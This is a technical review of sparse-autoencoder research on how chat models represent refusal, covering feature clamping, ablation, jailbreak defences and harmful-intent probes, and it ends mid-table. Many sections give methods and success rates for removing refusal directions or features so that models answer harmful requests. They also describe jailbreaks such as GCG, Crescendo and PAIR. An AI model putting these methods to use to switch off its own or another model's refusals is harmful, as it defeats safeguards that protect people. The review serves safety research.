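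Interpretability researchers rarely know in advance what features an SAE should find, so they often browse the features and pick those that look meaningful. The refusal direction gives them a target that doesn't depend on any SAE and demonstrably affects behaviour. If an SAE's features can't reproduce it, the SAE has lost something the model uses.

However, r may not represent refusal alone. It is a difference between two averages, so it contains everything that separates the two sets of prompts, which may include the dangerous topic, the recognition of harm and the decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that r could represent "harm" or "danger", and that their extraction method is probably not the best. A later study by Zhao and colleagues, which *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and a model may still represent a request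 as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

Removing r does not always disable refusal either. With r removed, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of the HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt, but with only 22.6% when it had its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines.

### Refusal involves more than one direction

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others concerned requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities, or treated it as a person.

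In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and crime, and the lowest was about −0.06. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because when Joad and colleagues computed the direction for one category several times from different prompts, the resulting directions had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 with each other.

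Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more, and Joad and colleagues compare the directions to a single control knob. At the strengths in their main comparison, however, Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts whichever direction they added, so its refusal rates show little about how the directions differ.

In a more informative test, Joad and colleagues removed a single safety direction from Gemma and gave it prompts that the intact model had refused. Gemma still refused 0% to 15% of the prompts in the safety categories, but 34% to 45% of those that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as a person. An SAE could therefore reproduce the safety direction perfectly and still lose part of what the model uses for other refusals. This matters less for judging safety than a gap among the harmful categories would, but it means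 one direction can't represent refusal in general.

The choice of prompts also affects how much control the direction has over refusal. In Gemma, removing the direction computed from any single category of prompts turned at most 14% of refusals into answers. Removing directions that the team built from more carefully selected prompts turned about 76% to 81% of refusals into answers. A direction can be very stable from sample to sample and still have little effect on refusal, so researchers should check that removing it stops refusals before using it to judge an SAE.

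### Rebuilding the direction from features

Feeding r into the SAE's encoder is not a reliable way to express it in terms of features. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) used a public SAE to encode a direction for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from Gemma 2 2B. Four of the five strongest features were the same as for a vector of zeros. The direction is much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's constant b_enc largely determines which features activate. Scaling the direction up doesn't help, because subtracting one average from another has removed the components that all activations share, and the SAE was trained on activations that contain them.

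The encoder also can't produce negative values, but a difference between two averages is negative for any feature that is more active on the prompts the direction points away from. In the corrigibility data, this was true of 51.2% of the features that were active on either kind of prompt. The encoder gives such features a value of zero, which makes them look irrelevant.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding each prompt's activation first and subtracting afterwards. Write z̄_i for the average activation of feature i and d_i for its direction. The rebuilt refusal direction is then

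r̂ = Σ_i (z̄_i on harmful prompts − z̄_i on harmless prompts) d_i

The decoder's constant b_dec is the same for both sets and cancels. Since every activation equals its reconstruction plus an error e, what the rebuilt direction lacks is

r − r̂ = (mean e on harmful prompts) − (mean e on harmless prompts)

The SAE can reconstruct each activation poorly and still reconstruct the refusal direction r well, as long as its average error is about the same for harmful and harmless requests, because the shared error cancels out.

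### Training on web text or on chats

In 2024, interpretability researchers used this method to test whether an SAE's training text affects how well it captures refusal. They trained two SAEs on layer 13 of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a 24-layer model. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. One was trained on the Pile, which is largely web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million real conversations with chatbots. The researchers put both datasets into Qwen's chat format so that formatting could not explain any difference between the SAEs.

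The standard scores suggested that the two SAEs were of similar quality. On chat text, they came out as follows.

| SAE trained on | Active features per token (L0) | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| Web text | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% |

The SAEs differed much more clearly in how well their features reconstructed the refusal direction, which the researchers computed from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. The chat SAE's reconstruction had a much higher cosine with the original and a much lower relative error, ‖r − r̂‖² / ‖r‖², which takes account of length as well as direction. The chat SAE also used fewer active features per token.

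They then tested how many features from each SAE it took to approximate r. They ranked the features by how much their mean activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts, took the top k, and used linear regression to find the weighted sum of their directions closest to r. It took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to beat a single feature from the chat SAE.

The features fit this result. The chat SAE's top two features were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and its third was active at the end of harmless ones. The web-text SAE's top feature was active on formatting tokens, often at the end of an answer, and its second was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text SAE feature closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent harm in general, and was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists".

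Finally, the researchers removed the direction of each SAE's best-aligned feature from every layer and token, and ran the model on 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat SAE's feature stopped more refusals than removing the web-text SAE's, and slightly more than removing r itself. The researchers counted refusals and spot-checked that the answers made sense, but didn't measure how harmful the answers were or how well the model kept its other abilities. They also edited the original activations, so the reconstruction error stayed in place.

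A likely explanation is that harmful instructions are rare on the web, although text about harmful things is common. An SAE has a limited number of features, and using one for something that almost never appears in its training text does little to improve its reconstructions. Templeton and colleagues also found that whether an SAE has a feature for a concept depends closely on how often the concept appears in the training data.

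Many public SAEs were trained on base models, which could also make them worse at reconstructing a chat model's refusal direction. To separate this effect from that of the training text, the researchers trained two more SAEs on the base version of the same Qwen model, one with web text and one with chats. The SAE trained on the base model with chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with web text, so the training text mattered more than the model for this purpose.

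The controls in this experiment are unusually good, but it covers one layer of one very small model, with a single SAE for each condition and an older SAE design. The specialised chat SAE also explained less of the variance on web text than the web-text SAE did (74.2% compared with 80.8%). *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) later used much more specialised training data, describing an SAE trained only on 134,218 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless.

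### A faithful copy can be spread over many features

An SAE can rebuild the refusal direction accurately even if no small group of its features resembles it. Suppose the refusal direction r is the sum of 100 feature directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so that r has length 10. All 100 features together reproduce r exactly, with a cosine of 1. Any single feature has a cosine of 0.1 with r, and any ten together have a cosine of about 0.32 (the square root of 10/100).

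A model spliced with this SAE would keep its whole refusal direction. But the ten most relevant features account for only a tenth of the direction's squared length, so someone reading just those might conclude that the SAE had missed refusal. The cosine for the full set of features is evidence about whether refusal survives splicing, while the regression on the top k features is evidence about whether people can find and understand the refusal signal. The web-text SAE for Qwen did worse on both measures, so its reconstruction was missing some of the refusal direction and the rest was spread across many features.

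### What a cosine of 0.98 or 0.86 leaves out

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give the best figures for a larger model in an appendix to *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, which mainly studies whether features cause refusal. They took public SAEs trained on the base Gemma 2 2B model and trained copies of them further on LMSYS-Chat-1M at layers 12 to 16. The refusal direction rebuilt with the original SAEs had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true direction, compared with 0.98 for the chat-tuned copies.

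Yeo and colleagues call this slightly higher fidelity, but the gap is larger than it looks. Let c be the cosine between r and r̂, and suppose we may stretch or shrink r̂ by any factor a to bring it as close to r as possible. The best version has length c‖r‖, and what is left over is at right angles to it. By Pythagoras,

‖r − a r̂‖² / ‖r‖² = 1 − c²

The chat-tuned SAEs (c = 0.98) lose 1 − 0.9604, or about 4%, of the refusal direction's squared length. The original SAEs (c = 0.86) lose 1 − 0.7396, or about 26%, which is more than six times as much. The missing part is about 20% as long as r for the chat-tuned SAEs and 51% as long for the originals.

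These are minimum losses, because the reconstruction is spliced into the model without being rescaled. A reconstruction with exactly the right direction but half the length has a cosine of 1 and still loses 25% of the squared length.

Joad and colleagues measured similar cosines, although in the larger Gemma 2 9B. They found about 0.98 between two estimates of the same direction from different prompts, so the chat-tuned SAEs' copy, at 0.98, is about as close as a second measurement would be. The original SAEs' copy, at 0.86, is as far off as the direction for a related kind of refusal, since they found the same cosine between the directions for hate speech and for potentially inappropriate topics.

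Neither figure measures the share of refusals lost. Refusal could survive a 26% loss if later layers mainly use the other 74%, while even a 4% loss could be serious if it fell on the part that carries the decision to refuse. For example, if r combined a harmfulness component of length 9.8 with a refusal component of length 2 at right angles to it, an SAE that kept the first and dropped the second would still score 0.98.

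Some of the improvement may come from extra training, because the chat-tuned SAEs were trained on more text than the originals and Yeo and colleagues did not train another set on the same amount of extra web text. In the Qwen experiment, both SAEs were trained on the same number of tokens and the one trained on chat text again did better, which makes it more likely that the chat text itself helped.

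The loss-recovered score again obscured most of the difference between the original and chat-tuned SAEs. When Yeo and colleagues tested both sets on answers that Gemma had written, every SAE recovered at least 98% of the loss. But the original SAEs added 0.125 to 0.179 nats to the intact model's loss of 0.299, while the chat-tuned ones added 0.022 to 0.036. The extra training therefore removed roughly three quarters or more of the added loss at each layer. On harmful prompts, the original SAEs gave a lower loss than the intact model, but that loss measures how well the model predicts the words of the user's request, so it is almost no evidence of whether the model would refuse.

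Joad and colleagues also obtained high cosines with SAEs trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. For each prompt, they added up the contributions of the top-ranked refusal features and compared the sum with the refusal direction for the prompt's category. The average cosine per category ranged from 0.85 to 0.97. Nearly the same features appeared in all 11 categories. At layer 20, 893 features were among the top 1,000 for every category. They conclude that the refusal directions are different mixtures of largely shared features. That is plausible, though a list of 1,000 is long enough to include many features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones.

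### A faithful average can hide failures on single prompts

The directions r and r̂ are averages over many prompts, so they can match even when the SAE reconstructs individual prompts badly. Suppose every harmful prompt has a refusal component of 10 and every harmless prompt has none. If the SAE changes this component to 20 on half of the harmful prompts and 0 on the other half, the errors of +10 and −10 cancel and the average is still 10. The rebuilt direction then has a cosine of 1 with the original and a relative error of 0. But a spliced model processes each prompt separately, so it might refuse the first half and answer the second.

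Such a failure could be systematic. For example, an SAE might exaggerate the refusal signal on blunt requests and weaken it on disguised ones. Researchers compute the refusal direction mostly from blunt prompts, so an average over those prompts would reveal little about disguised requests.

Individual prompts can differ a lot from the average in Joad and colleagues' results. For safety requests from one benchmark, CoCoNot, the mean cosine was 0.849 with a standard deviation of 0.209. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, a spread that large means at least one prompt scored about 0.56 or lower. For XSTest, the mean was 0.969 and the standard deviation 0.017. A low score may mean that the SAE failed, or that the prompt's original activation also differed from the average. To tell these apart, one would measure the component along r for each prompt before and after reconstruction, and check whether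 it decreases for prompts that the intact model refuses.

### Base-model features that respond to harmful requests in chat models

SAEs trained on base models capture some of the refusal direction, even though base models refuse far less often than chat models. This may be because chat training mostly changes when existing features become active and creates few new ones, as Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Feature Drift*. Using web text, they trained SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models, then applied them to the chat versions. Reconstruction on chat text became only about 7–8% worse. But where the base and chat models' activations for the same token clearly differed, the two typically shared only 10% to 50% of their active features.

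Galichin and colleagues studied layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. They ranked SAE features by how much their activity rose from harmless to harmful instructions, once in the base model and once in the chat model, using the same SAE for both. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 features. They then combined the top k features from each list, choosing weights to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. The table gives the resulting cosines.

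| Number of features (k) | Features chosen in the base model | Features chosen in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

The features that respond to harmful instructions in the chat model are clearly better, but 64 of them miss about 74% of the direction's squared length. The original SAEs that Yeo and colleagues used on the same model reached 0.86 with all their features. The comparison is loose because the SAEs differ, but it suggests that much of the direction lies outside the top 64. Galichin and colleagues also allowed only positive weights and considered only features more active on harmful prompts. This excludes features that are active on harmless requests, one of which was among the top three in the Qwen experiment.

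Despite the low cosine, the rebuilt direction had a strong effect. Removing the 64-feature version from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as low as with the true refusal direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests. The version built from the base model's list had a much weaker effect. Removing it left about 70% of answers safe, and adding it made the model refuse less than 5% of the harmless requests.

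A direction with a low cosine can therefore still have considerable control over refusal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found something similar for questions that a model can't answer. Three directions in Qwen3-1.7B were 50 to 81 degrees apart (cosines of about 0.64 to 0.16), yet pushing the activations along any of them made most of the model's wrong answers begin like refusals. Only about a third became full refusals.

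Galichin and colleagues edited the model's original activations, however, so their experiment can't show whether refusal would survive splicing.

Their results also can't rule out that chat training creates new directions. An SAE trained only on a base model can describe the chat model only with features it found in the base model. If chat training had created a new refusal direction, the part of it that those features can't express would end up in the reconstruction error.

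## Can a handful of features switch refusal on or off?

Clamping a single SAE feature can make a chat model refuse far more often, and suppressing a larger group can make it stop refusing. Most of the experiments that show this add the reconstruction error back, so they measure how much the features control refusal, not whether refusal would survive if the SAE's reconstruction replaced the model's activations.

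### Turning refusal up with one feature

O'Brien and colleagues looked for features that produce refusals by asking Phi-3 Mini for a guide to making a Molotov cocktail and collecting the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each one in turn to 12, a value high enough to change the model's answers, and counted refusals on 250 WildGuard prompts. Clamping feature 22373 raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most. In their main experiments, they clamped only this feature and added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back.

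| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 90.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU score | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K score | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The feature influences refusal, but clamping it did not make the model better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. On WildGuard, the gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts was 52 percentage points without steering, 50 at a clamp value of 10, and 28 at a clamp value of 12.

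The model also lost much of its general ability. At 12, it kept only about a quarter of its margin over guessing on MMLU. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so the drop came from wrong answers. On MMLU, the model picked option C far more often than any other.

To test whether the drop in benchmark scores was specific to refusal, the researchers clamped a feature for Western philosophy, which had also been active during the Molotov refusal. Scores fell again, in some cases further than with the refusal feature, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from clamping features to high values rather than from a special link between refusal and ability.

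Clamping the philosophy feature also changed refusal. In the 250-prompt search, clamping it to 12 cut refusals of unsafe prompts from about 58% to 34% and raised refusals of safe prompts from about 6% to 30%. So a large change in refusal after clamping a feature is weak evidence that the feature represents refusal.

Milder settings had smaller side effects. Clamping a different refusal feature to 12 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts to 79.1% and of safe ones to 19.5%, and the model scored 76.9% on GSM8K. Clamping both features to 4 cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds optimised strings of text to a request, from 53.8% to 13.0%. The MMLU score fell by 3 points and the GSM8K score rose by 2.

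Sometimes a written instruction worked about as well as steering. Against Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns, a system prompt about safety cut the average success rate from 55.9% to 29.4%, while clamping the refusal feature to 12 cut it to 32.6%. The system prompt left the MMLU score at 68.0%. However, it was much less effective than steering on WildGuard's unsafe prompts, where the model refused only 69.5% with the system prompt.

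O'Brien and colleagues did not compare the feature with dense steering, which adds a direction such as the refusal direction to the activations without using an SAE. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, made that comparison in Gemma 2 9B, using harmful prompts that the unsteered model answered 91% of the time. Reducing this to 30% with dense steering lowered the model's scores by 3 points on GSM8K and 1 on MMLU, while doing so by amplifying refusal features lowered them by 19 and 6. At least in this model, dense steering can make refusals more common with little loss of capability, but amplifying SAE features is a poor way to do it.

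### Turning refusal off with twenty features

To test whether a model normally relies on such features, researchers weaken or remove them on prompts that it refuses.

Removing one feature does very little to weaken refusal. Luo and colleagues ablated the top refusal features of Gemma 2 9B one at a time. Ablating the most strongly aligned feature raised harmful compliance from zero to at most 4%, and the average effect was below 0.2 points.

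Yeo and colleagues edited 20 features at once in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, they started with the features in each layer that aligned best with the refusal direction, then kept those with the largest estimated effect on whether the answer begins with "I", as in "I cannot help". Their formula for the activation includes the reconstruction error, which implies they added it back, though they do not say so outright.

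Suppressing these 20 features made both models comply with many harmful requests. In Gemma, this worked much better than suppressing features chosen by alignment alone, but in Llama, features chosen that way also worked.

The edit was stronger than ablation, however. Yeo and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation z_i by a negative number c, which shifts the model's activation by

(c − 1) z_i d_i

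Ablation corresponds to c = 0. The experiments used c = −1 for Llama and c = −3 for Gemma, which subtract two and four times as much as ablation would. The result shows that the features strongly control refusal, but it does not show that removing their normal contribution would be enough to end it.

They also tested the features on the same prompts they had used to choose them. This suited their aim of explaining particular refusals, but the success rates do not show how well a fixed set of 20 features would work on new requests.

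The side effects were much milder than those of clamping one feature to 12. Gemma's GSM8K score fell from 62.2% to 60.1%, and Llama's rose from 83.7% to 84.2%. The largest drop was Llama's on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 81.7% to 77.6%. On answers to ordinary instructions, Llama's prediction loss rose from 0.145 to 0.224 nats, while removing the refusal direction instead raised it only to 0.150. In Gemma, removing the direction gave the higher loss, 0.337 compared with 0.310 for the features.

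### Separate features for harm and refusal

Yeo and colleagues also asked whether the models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse. They took seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm, and found the 20 most important features for each. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on all seven lists. They called the shared features "refusal features" and the category-specific ones "harm features".

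Suppressing the shared features ended refusals more often than suppressing the category-specific ones, even within the category the specific features came from. In Llama, suppressing only the category-specific features had little effect.

The harm features seem to help activate the refusal features. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features, the activity of the refusal features at the end of the prompt fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set 100 times as large reduced it by only 5% and 19%. Suppressing the harm features also lowered the probability that the answer would begin with "I" by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random features.

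Jailbreaks provide further evidence that harm and refusal features are separate. Yeo and colleagues took disguised harmful requests that the models had answered and had another model restate them bluntly. For the requests that the models then refused, they compared feature activity between the two versions. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% less active on the disguised version but the harm features only 10% less, which fits a model that still detects the dangerous topic but no longer refuses. In Gemma, the refusal features fell by 73% and the harm features by 49%, so the disguise weakened both. When the models refused a request despite its disguise, the refusal features fell by much less, 18% in Gemma and 10% in Llama.

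The experiments support a chain in which topic-specific features activate more general ones, but it is less certain that the general ones represent the decision to refuse. A feature counts as a refusal feature if it matters for all seven categories, and a general danger feature would also pass that test. The two groups also align almost equally well with the refusal direction, with average cosines of 0.23 and 0.19.

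### Features that switch on when others are removed

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used true ablation on the same two models and added the reconstruction error back. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched for a set of features whose removal would lead to a harmful answer, then discarded the features that made little difference. They used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers.

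| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered harmfully by the intact model | 4 | 71 |
| Prompts answered harmfully after ablation | about 284 (33%) | about 603 (70%) |
| Different features removed, over all prompts | 2,538 | 110 |
| Prompts answered harmfully when only the active features are removed | 103 | 372 |

Removing equal numbers of randomly chosen active features led to harmful answers on five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama, so the choice of features matters. But even without the selected features, Gemma kept refusing two thirds of the prompts. Those refusals depended on features outside the search or on the reconstruction error, which the experiment left in place.

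Removing Llama's 110 features also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so they may not be a compact refusal mechanism. Its loss on the Pile rose from 2.46 to 3.35 nats, averaged over the feature sets for different prompts, whereas removing the refusal direction left it at 2.46. Prakash and colleagues describe the loss as slightly higher, which understates an increase of almost 0.9 nats. Only seven of the 110 features had labels related to harm, violence or safety, while 22 had labels related to punctuation. The model probably needs some of these features to write any text, including refusals.

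Prakash and colleagues' most surprising result is in the last row of the table. Many of the features they had identified as critical, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on these prompts. When they left the inactive features out of the ablation, the models went back to refusing many of the prompts. This is surprising because an inactive feature already contributes zero, so ablating it should change nothing.

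Their explanation is that the inactive features are backups. Removing the active features changes the input to later layers, which switches on the backups and restores the refusal. Interpretability researchers call this the hydra effect. A feature can therefore be part of the refusal mechanism even if it is never active during a normal refusal.

Some of the apparent backups, especially in Llama, may be a side effect of disturbing an unusual token. About 74% of Llama's dormant features switched on at system tokens, nearly always at the special token that marks the start of the text. Yeo and colleagues excluded that token from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large and, they found, uninformative.

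The case is stronger in Gemma, where the features switched on at a wider range of tokens. Clamping them to high values made the model tell a user, "Meditation is illegal and I will not answer your question". In Llama, clamping produced mostly garbled text that repeated "no" many times.

Prakash and colleagues then looked for further features that interact with the first set. In Llama, removing only these additional features ended refusal on 330 of the 372 prompts in the table's last row. So two groups with no features in common can each be enough to end refusal. But the groups are not independent, because removing the second switched off 12% of the active features in the first, on average, and cut the activity of the rest by 81%.

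Features that are active when a model refuses often don't sustain the refusal. Prakash and colleagues adapted the first step of O'Brien and colleagues' search by ablating features that were active on several tokens of a prompt. At best, Gemma then gave harmful answers to 10% of prompts and Llama to 7%.

### Comparing features with a dense direction

If SAE features isolated refusal well, editing them should change refusal while disturbing the model less than a dense direction does. Luo and colleagues show that whether this happens depends heavily on how the comparison is set up. They measured disturbance as the length of the change to each token's activation, divided by the length of the original activation.

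Comparing dense and SAE edits is meaningful only if the edits are the same size, because a weaker edit will always look gentler. A fair test also applies both at the same layer. Researchers often apply a dense direction at every layer but usually edit SAE features at only one, so the same total change is spread across many small edits in the dense method and concentrated in one large edit in the SAE method.

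The two methods can also move an activation in different directions, because removing a set of features can only move it within the space that their directions span. Luo and colleagues therefore added a second dense baseline, for which they projected the refusal direction onto that space.

They also counted only coherent harmful answers. When they removed 3,200 features from Gemma 2 9B, 31% of its answers were coherent, but Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, still marked some of the garbled text as unsafe. A person checked 30 of these garbled answers and found all of them degenerate. With 1,600 features removed, 25 of 30 answers that were coherent and marked unsafe were truly harmful.

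SAE ablation drew coherent harmful answers from Gemma 2 9B on 7 to 10 percentage points more prompts than a dense direction applied at every layer, for the same total change. When all the methods acted at layer 20, the dense direction did better. The table shows the share of prompts that received a coherent harmful answer. The intact model had refused all of these prompts.

| Relative size of change | SAE ablation | Dense direction | Dense direction within the features' span |
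|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13.5% (400 features) | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 0.20 | 16.3% (800 features) | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.31 | 20.9% (1,600 features) | 49.6% | 41.4% |

Only the gap between 13.5% and 14.2% could easily be due to chance. At the largest change, the dense direction beat SAE ablation by 29 points, and SAE ablation also lowered MMLU and GSM8K scores more. HarmBench's classifier gave lower rates but the same order, with 14.5%, 38.2% and 29.1% at the largest change.

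A likely reason is that the dense method changes the activation only along the refusal direction, while removing hundreds of features also moves it in other directions. The projected baseline worked well with a push confined to the features' span, which shows that the span was not the main obstacle and that ablation was an inefficient way to produce such a push.

Luo and colleagues do not say whether they added the reconstruction error back, but they appear to have done so. Removing 1,600 random features from Gemma 2 27B changed the activations by only 2% of their length. Dropping the error would normally cause a far larger change by itself.

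In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, SAE ablation kept a large advantage over dense steering applied at every layer, but Luo and colleagues did not run the same-layer comparison on these models. In Llama, SAE ablation produced coherent harmful answers at a rate 30 to 38 percentage points higher than dense steering, which never exceeded 5.7%, even at more than twice the size of the largest SAE change. Luo and colleagues attribute this gap to the way Llama represents refusal. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Yeo and colleagues, who found that removing the refusal direction worked so well in the same model that they treated it as the upper bound for feature methods. The dense baseline in Luo and colleagues' test may therefore have been weak.

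In Gemma 2 27B, removing 1,600 features led to coherent harmful answers on 75% of prompts, with a relative change of 0.28. The weakest dense setting led to such answers on 43% of prompts, but its relative change was 0.60, so there was no dense result with a similarly small change for comparison.

For the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, the share of answers counted as harmful depended heavily on the judge. After 1,600 features were removed, Llama Guard and the coherence check counted 47.7% of answers as harmful, while HarmBench's classifier counted 0.8%. The model had also lost much of its ability to do arithmetic. Yeo and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues also used this model, but they judged answers with HarmBench's classifier and removed features more selectively, so their results are less exposed to this problem.

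### Using features to defend against jailbreaks

The best results for SAE steering come from Assogba and colleagues, who tried to restore safe behaviour under attack. Their method pairs a harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak. They compare feature activations on the words that both prompts share, and keep the features whose activations shift consistently when the jailbreak is added. When the model is in use, they shift those features back towards their values for the plain request.

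Comparing the same words in both contexts removes many irrelevant differences. A jailbreak prompt is usually longer than a plain request and has its own format and style. An average over each whole prompt mixes these differences with whatever stops the model from refusing.

They learned the shifts from 2,020 pairs covering five jailbreak templates, then tested them on 4,848 prompts, more than half of which used kinds of attack absent from training. The main baseline was a dense shift at the same layer, computed from the average difference between jailbreak prompts and plain requests. They compared the safest setting of each method at a given loss of utility, without matching the size of the change.

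The SAE method gave a better trade-off than the dense shift in all four models, on both familiar and unfamiliar attacks. It also did better against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. A form of adversarial training reached higher peak safety in three of the four models, but it used about twice as much data and offered no way to adjust the trade-off afterwards.

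The main drawback was weaker instruction following. Scores on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit requirements, fell roughly in line with the gain in safety, while MMLU scores hardly changed in most cases. This is a much better outcome than clamping one feature to 12 produced. Assogba and colleagues attribute earlier failures partly to using only a few features, and their own method often needed tens to hundreds. However, their utility score combined only MMLU, IFEval and fluency, so it did not count wrongful refusals of harmless requests, which were one of the largest problems in Phi-3 Mini.

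Because the method restores the reconstruction error, the whole edit amounts to adding one dense vector once the features and strength are fixed:

v = α Σ_i Δ_i d_i

Here α is the steering strength, Δ_i is the average shift of feature i, and the sum runs over the selected features. Assogba and colleagues confirmed that adding v gives the same result as running the SAE and is 13 to 29 times faster.

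The advantage therefore comes from using the SAE to choose a better vector, and the model can then run without the SAE. This is compatible with the result of Luo and colleagues, who started from a dense direction that already worked well and could not match it by removing features. Assogba and colleagues started from a noisy average, and selecting features helped remove the noise. They did not report a comparison with adding the ordinary refusal direction, so it is unclear whether their vector would beat the best dense one.

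### A case where clamping did nothing

Editing features can also have no effect. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could correct mistakes in medical triage. The researchers gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, and 144 of them contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. The model flagged 65 hazards and missed 79.

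They trained an SAE on the model's activations for these cases and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They clamped the top 20 to the average level those features had when the model caught the hazard, and also to twice that level. Neither level corrected any of the 79 misses or disrupted any of the 65 correct answers. Clamping random features also changed nothing. By contrast, adding a dense vector at a later layer, at high strength, corrected 19 misses and disrupted 4 correct answers.

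Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. A simpler possibility is that the edit was too small. Their SAE had an average of 1,455 active features per token, so it was barely sparse, and setting 20 of them to ordinary values may hardly have moved the activation. They do not report in the main text how much the activation changed or whether they added the reconstruction error back. They also trained the SAE on only about 63,000 tokens, compared with 2 billion for the Phi-3 Mini SAE.

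The experiment concerns medical danger rather than harmful requests, so it is not evidence against refusal features in particular. It does show that clamping the top 20 features can leave the model's behaviour unchanged even when thousands of features are statistically associated with a property.

### Influence over refusal is not the whole of refusal

A set of features can switch refusal on and off while containing only part of the refusal signal. Suppose a harmful request produces a refusal component of length 10, and the model refuses whenever this component is longer than 6. One feature contributes 3, four smaller features contribute 1 each, and the remaining 3 is in the reconstruction error.

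The large feature and two of the small ones together contribute 5. Removing them leaves a component of 5, so the model stops refusing. Clamping the large feature until it contributes 7 makes the model refuse a harmless request. These three features pass both control tests, but they hold only half of the signal. With only their contributions, the component would be 5 and the model would not refuse.

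The same seems to be true of Gemma 2 9B. Luo and colleagues removed the top 1,600 features, whose span covers 84% of the refusal direction's length, or about 71% of its squared length. A random 1,600-dimensional subspace of the model's 3,584 dimensions would cover about 45% of the squared length. The features therefore capture the direction better than chance, but they miss about 29% of its squared length, and the model gave coherent harmful answers to only about a fifth of the prompts after Luo and colleagues removed them.

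Backup features make it even harder to show that a set is complete. If refusal persists after an ablation, the set may have been irrelevant, or it may have carried the entire signal until other features took over. If refusal stops, the set may have held only enough of the signal to push the model below its threshold for refusing. To show that a set contains everything the model needs to refuse, an experimenter would have to keep those features, remove all the others and the reconstruction error, and check that the model still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

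## Can harmful intent be detected from SAE features as well as from raw activations?

Classifiers can usually detect harmful requests from SAE features, but in most direct comparisons they do at least as well with the raw activations. The gap tends to be small when a classifier can use many features, but it grows when the classifier can use only a few or when the test prompts differ from the training prompts. The model runs on its original activations in these experiments, so they don't test whether it would still refuse if those activations were replaced by the SAE's reconstruction.

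### Google DeepMind's comparison

In the best-known comparison, published in March 2025, Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, one for each number in the activation, so it can fit many accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features can fit fewer of them.

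They used the chat version of the model and read its activations at layer 20. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test differed from the training set in its sources, its jailbreaks, and the innocent instructions used to make dangerous-looking texts harmless.

| | Training | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Harmful requests from HarmBench, ordinary instructions from Alpaca | Harmful requests from AdvBench, prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
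| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and a string of optimised text | Two other published jailbreaks |
| Innocent instructions | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; find synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

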